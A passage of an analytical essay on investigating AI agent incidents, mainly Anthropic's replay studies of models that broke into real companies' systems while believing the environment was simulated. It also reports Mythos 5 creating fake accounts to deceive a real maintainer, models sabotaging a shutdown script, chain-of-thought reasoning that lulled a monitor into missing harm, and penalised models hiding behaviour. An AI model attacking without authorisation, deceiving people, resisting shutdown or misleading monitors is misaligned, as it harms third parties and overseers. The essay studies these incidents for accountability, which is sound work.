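The same tests gave different results for the other two models that Anthropic studied in depth, an unreleased research model and Claude Opus 4.7.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its explanation | The internet was simulated | The internet was a replica | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Effect of signs that the target was real | Almost none | It occasionally stopped | None |
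| What reliably stopped the original attack | A plain notice that the server was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

After its assigned target shut down, the research model at least ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion. It judged 31% of the evidence from this period to be real, while a separate copy shown each piece in isolation judged 66% to be real. After breaking into another organisation's system, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped the attack.

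The model may have stopped by chance rather than out of conscience. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further group of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The real company's name did affect whether the model stopped, because it never stopped when the name was replaced with a fictitious one.

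In another test, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task if it gave a valid justification, and that it wouldn't be penalised. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started where it had lost its target. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real. This resembles the case for non-punitive reporting by people, but Anthropic added the exit and the promise of no penalty together, so the test doesn't show which one mattered.

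If a model is given a way to end a task, it also has to work. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept the task running. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into someone else's machine. The break-in might not have happened without the fault, though the fault doesn't excuse it.

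Opus 4.7's fault was closest to misreading its instructions. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic replayed its decision with different clues:

- With no changes, it acted against the real site in about 69% of replays.
- With a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the figure was about 67%.
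- With a banner on the site saying that access was not permitted, it was about 23%, and almost all of those replays involved only reading data.
- With a note from the operator prohibiting access, it was zero.

Permission affected the model's behaviour, but its reasoning questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. Asked whether it was authorised, the model said yes in 75% of answers, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. A person who attacked a real company's systems without checking for permission would be reckless too, so the lack of clearer instructions explains only part of what happened.

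### Anthropic's verdict and its limits

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what they had done.

Anthropic is judging its own models here, and its methods have weaknesses. Language models graded most of the answers, and staff couldn't check them all. In the longer replays, a Claude model also simulated the responses of real systems. Most replays began partway through a session, so a model may have continued a harmful course because it was already in the transcript. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

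Its edits also changed what the models were likely to believe, but Ward's definition requires guaranteeing an outcome. Giving Mythos 5 the secret just before it published the package would match that definition more closely. If it then stopped, publishing had been only a means of completing the task.

Anthropic's own choices partly explain the behavior. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with certain tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked and one without them. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable. In a later experiment, a copy trained on a wider set of such tasks had a median biased-reasoning score of 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake. Investigators who judge a model reckless should also examine how it was trained, just as a hospital investigating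 a nurse's mistake should check whether its medicine cabinet is badly designed.

METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but doesn't appear to have published its findings. Its November report on Anthropic is separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

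### The fake accounts

In a fifth incident, which Anthropic's finding about concealment didn't cover, Mythos 5 deceived a real person. This happened in July during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the maintainer refused it, the model created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

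Under Ward's definition, the model almost certainly intended to persuade the maintainer, because it would not have needed the fake accounts if the maintainer had already accepted the code. An agent can therefore deceive someone on purpose while only trying to finish its task. Whether the model intended to deceive a *real* person again depends on what it believed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that, in its reasoning, the model treated the project's maintainers as simulated but described other users in the same conversation as real people.

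Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began this attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. According to Infobae, inserting a warning about real people into the model's notes before the attack cut that rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. As with the reminders of scope, intervening early worked much better than intervening late.

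AISI's own experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. This is harder to explain as a factual mistake, although a model's answers to direct questions may not reflect what guides its behaviour the rest of the time.

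These experiments were simulations, so a model that dismissed the people in them as simulated was right. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Their recommendation seems sensible for deciding whether a model is safe to use, because the model may make the same assumption when the people are real, but it is less helpful for deciding what the model meant.

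### The case against reading in intent

Some researchers think their field attributes intent to models too readily. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They warn against describing models in human terms without good controls or a clear theory of what those terms mean.

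Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) re-examined an experiment in which models had sabotaged a shutdown script in what looked like self-preservation. The models had been told both to finish their tasks and to allow a shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The models had apparently resisted because they were trying to complete their tasks and their instructions conflicted.

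The Claude incidents partly fit this pattern. None of the four original prompts stated which systems were in scope, and a clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. But ambiguity explains less of what Mythos 5 did, because in most replays it ignored a clear statement of scope after only three more turns.

Replays with controls also partly answer the complaint about anecdotes, since they show what changes the behaviour, but they can't show how common it is. Anthropic tried to estimate this by building a new simulated security test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. But the test used another AI system to try to provoke the behaviour, and every model that caused severe harm had expressed the belief that at least part of its environment was fake. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

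Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They can call an agent reckless without settling this, if "reckless" just means that the agent keeps acting when someone adds evidence of danger. A law that refers to deception requires more than this test, because deceiving someone normally means trying to make them believe something false.

### When the explanation persuades the reviewer

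A model's stated reasons can also mislead whoever reviews a flag. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed it only the messages, actions and results.

Removing the chain of thought isn't always better. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. It's safer to run the monitor with and without the chain of thought and have a person look at cases where the results differ.

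When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. METR's chief scientist called the resulting analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR noticed no lies by the model but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

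Punishing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought could make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of whether it meant harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide their undesirable behaviour. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have a reason not to penalise its contents in training, much as a hospital that wants nurses to describe their errors has a reason not to punish them for it.

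### The records an investigator needs

All of these tests require good records. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

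The hosting firm's activity log would contain the prompt, the agent's chain of thought, and every command and result. If the agent shortened its own history to save space, the log would also need the original text. The tool records might show that a search had returned the wrong folder. To replay the deletion, an investigator would also need the same version of the model, with the same instructions and surrounding software. The hosting firm probably couldn't provide the model, so the developer would have to keep old versions and let investigators use them.

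Public databases rarely contain any of this. For example, the PocketOS founder published the agent's explanation, but nobody could use it to replay the deletion. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, asking what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer that independent researchers do this, or at least review the work closely.

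### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

A company can match its response to the evidence it has.

| Evidence | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | Keeping the transcript and having someone read it | The cause, and whether anything went wrong |
| An explanation given afterwards | Testing that explanation | Whether it is true |
| A plan to deceive or do harm, written before the act | Stopping the agent while someone investigates | Whether the agent misunderstood its situation |
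| An innocent reason, written before the act | Testing whether removing that reason changes the act | Whether the agent acted for that reason |
| One edit that changes the act in repeated replays | Treating the edited detail as a likely cause | Whether the edit changed something else as well |
| Several controlled tests that agree | A provisional finding of misreading, recklessness or intent | How often the model would do it elsewhere |

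The number of replays matters too. If an edit stops a harmful act in all 20 independent replays, the true rate of the act after the edit could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. An investigator learns even less about other situations by replaying from a single point in one transcript, no matter how many replays they run.

People should report an incident without waiting for the strongest evidence. Anthropic published its assessment about six weeks after its July statement, but California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In a first report, the reporter can describe what the model did, quote the reason it gave and state that nobody has tested that reason yet.
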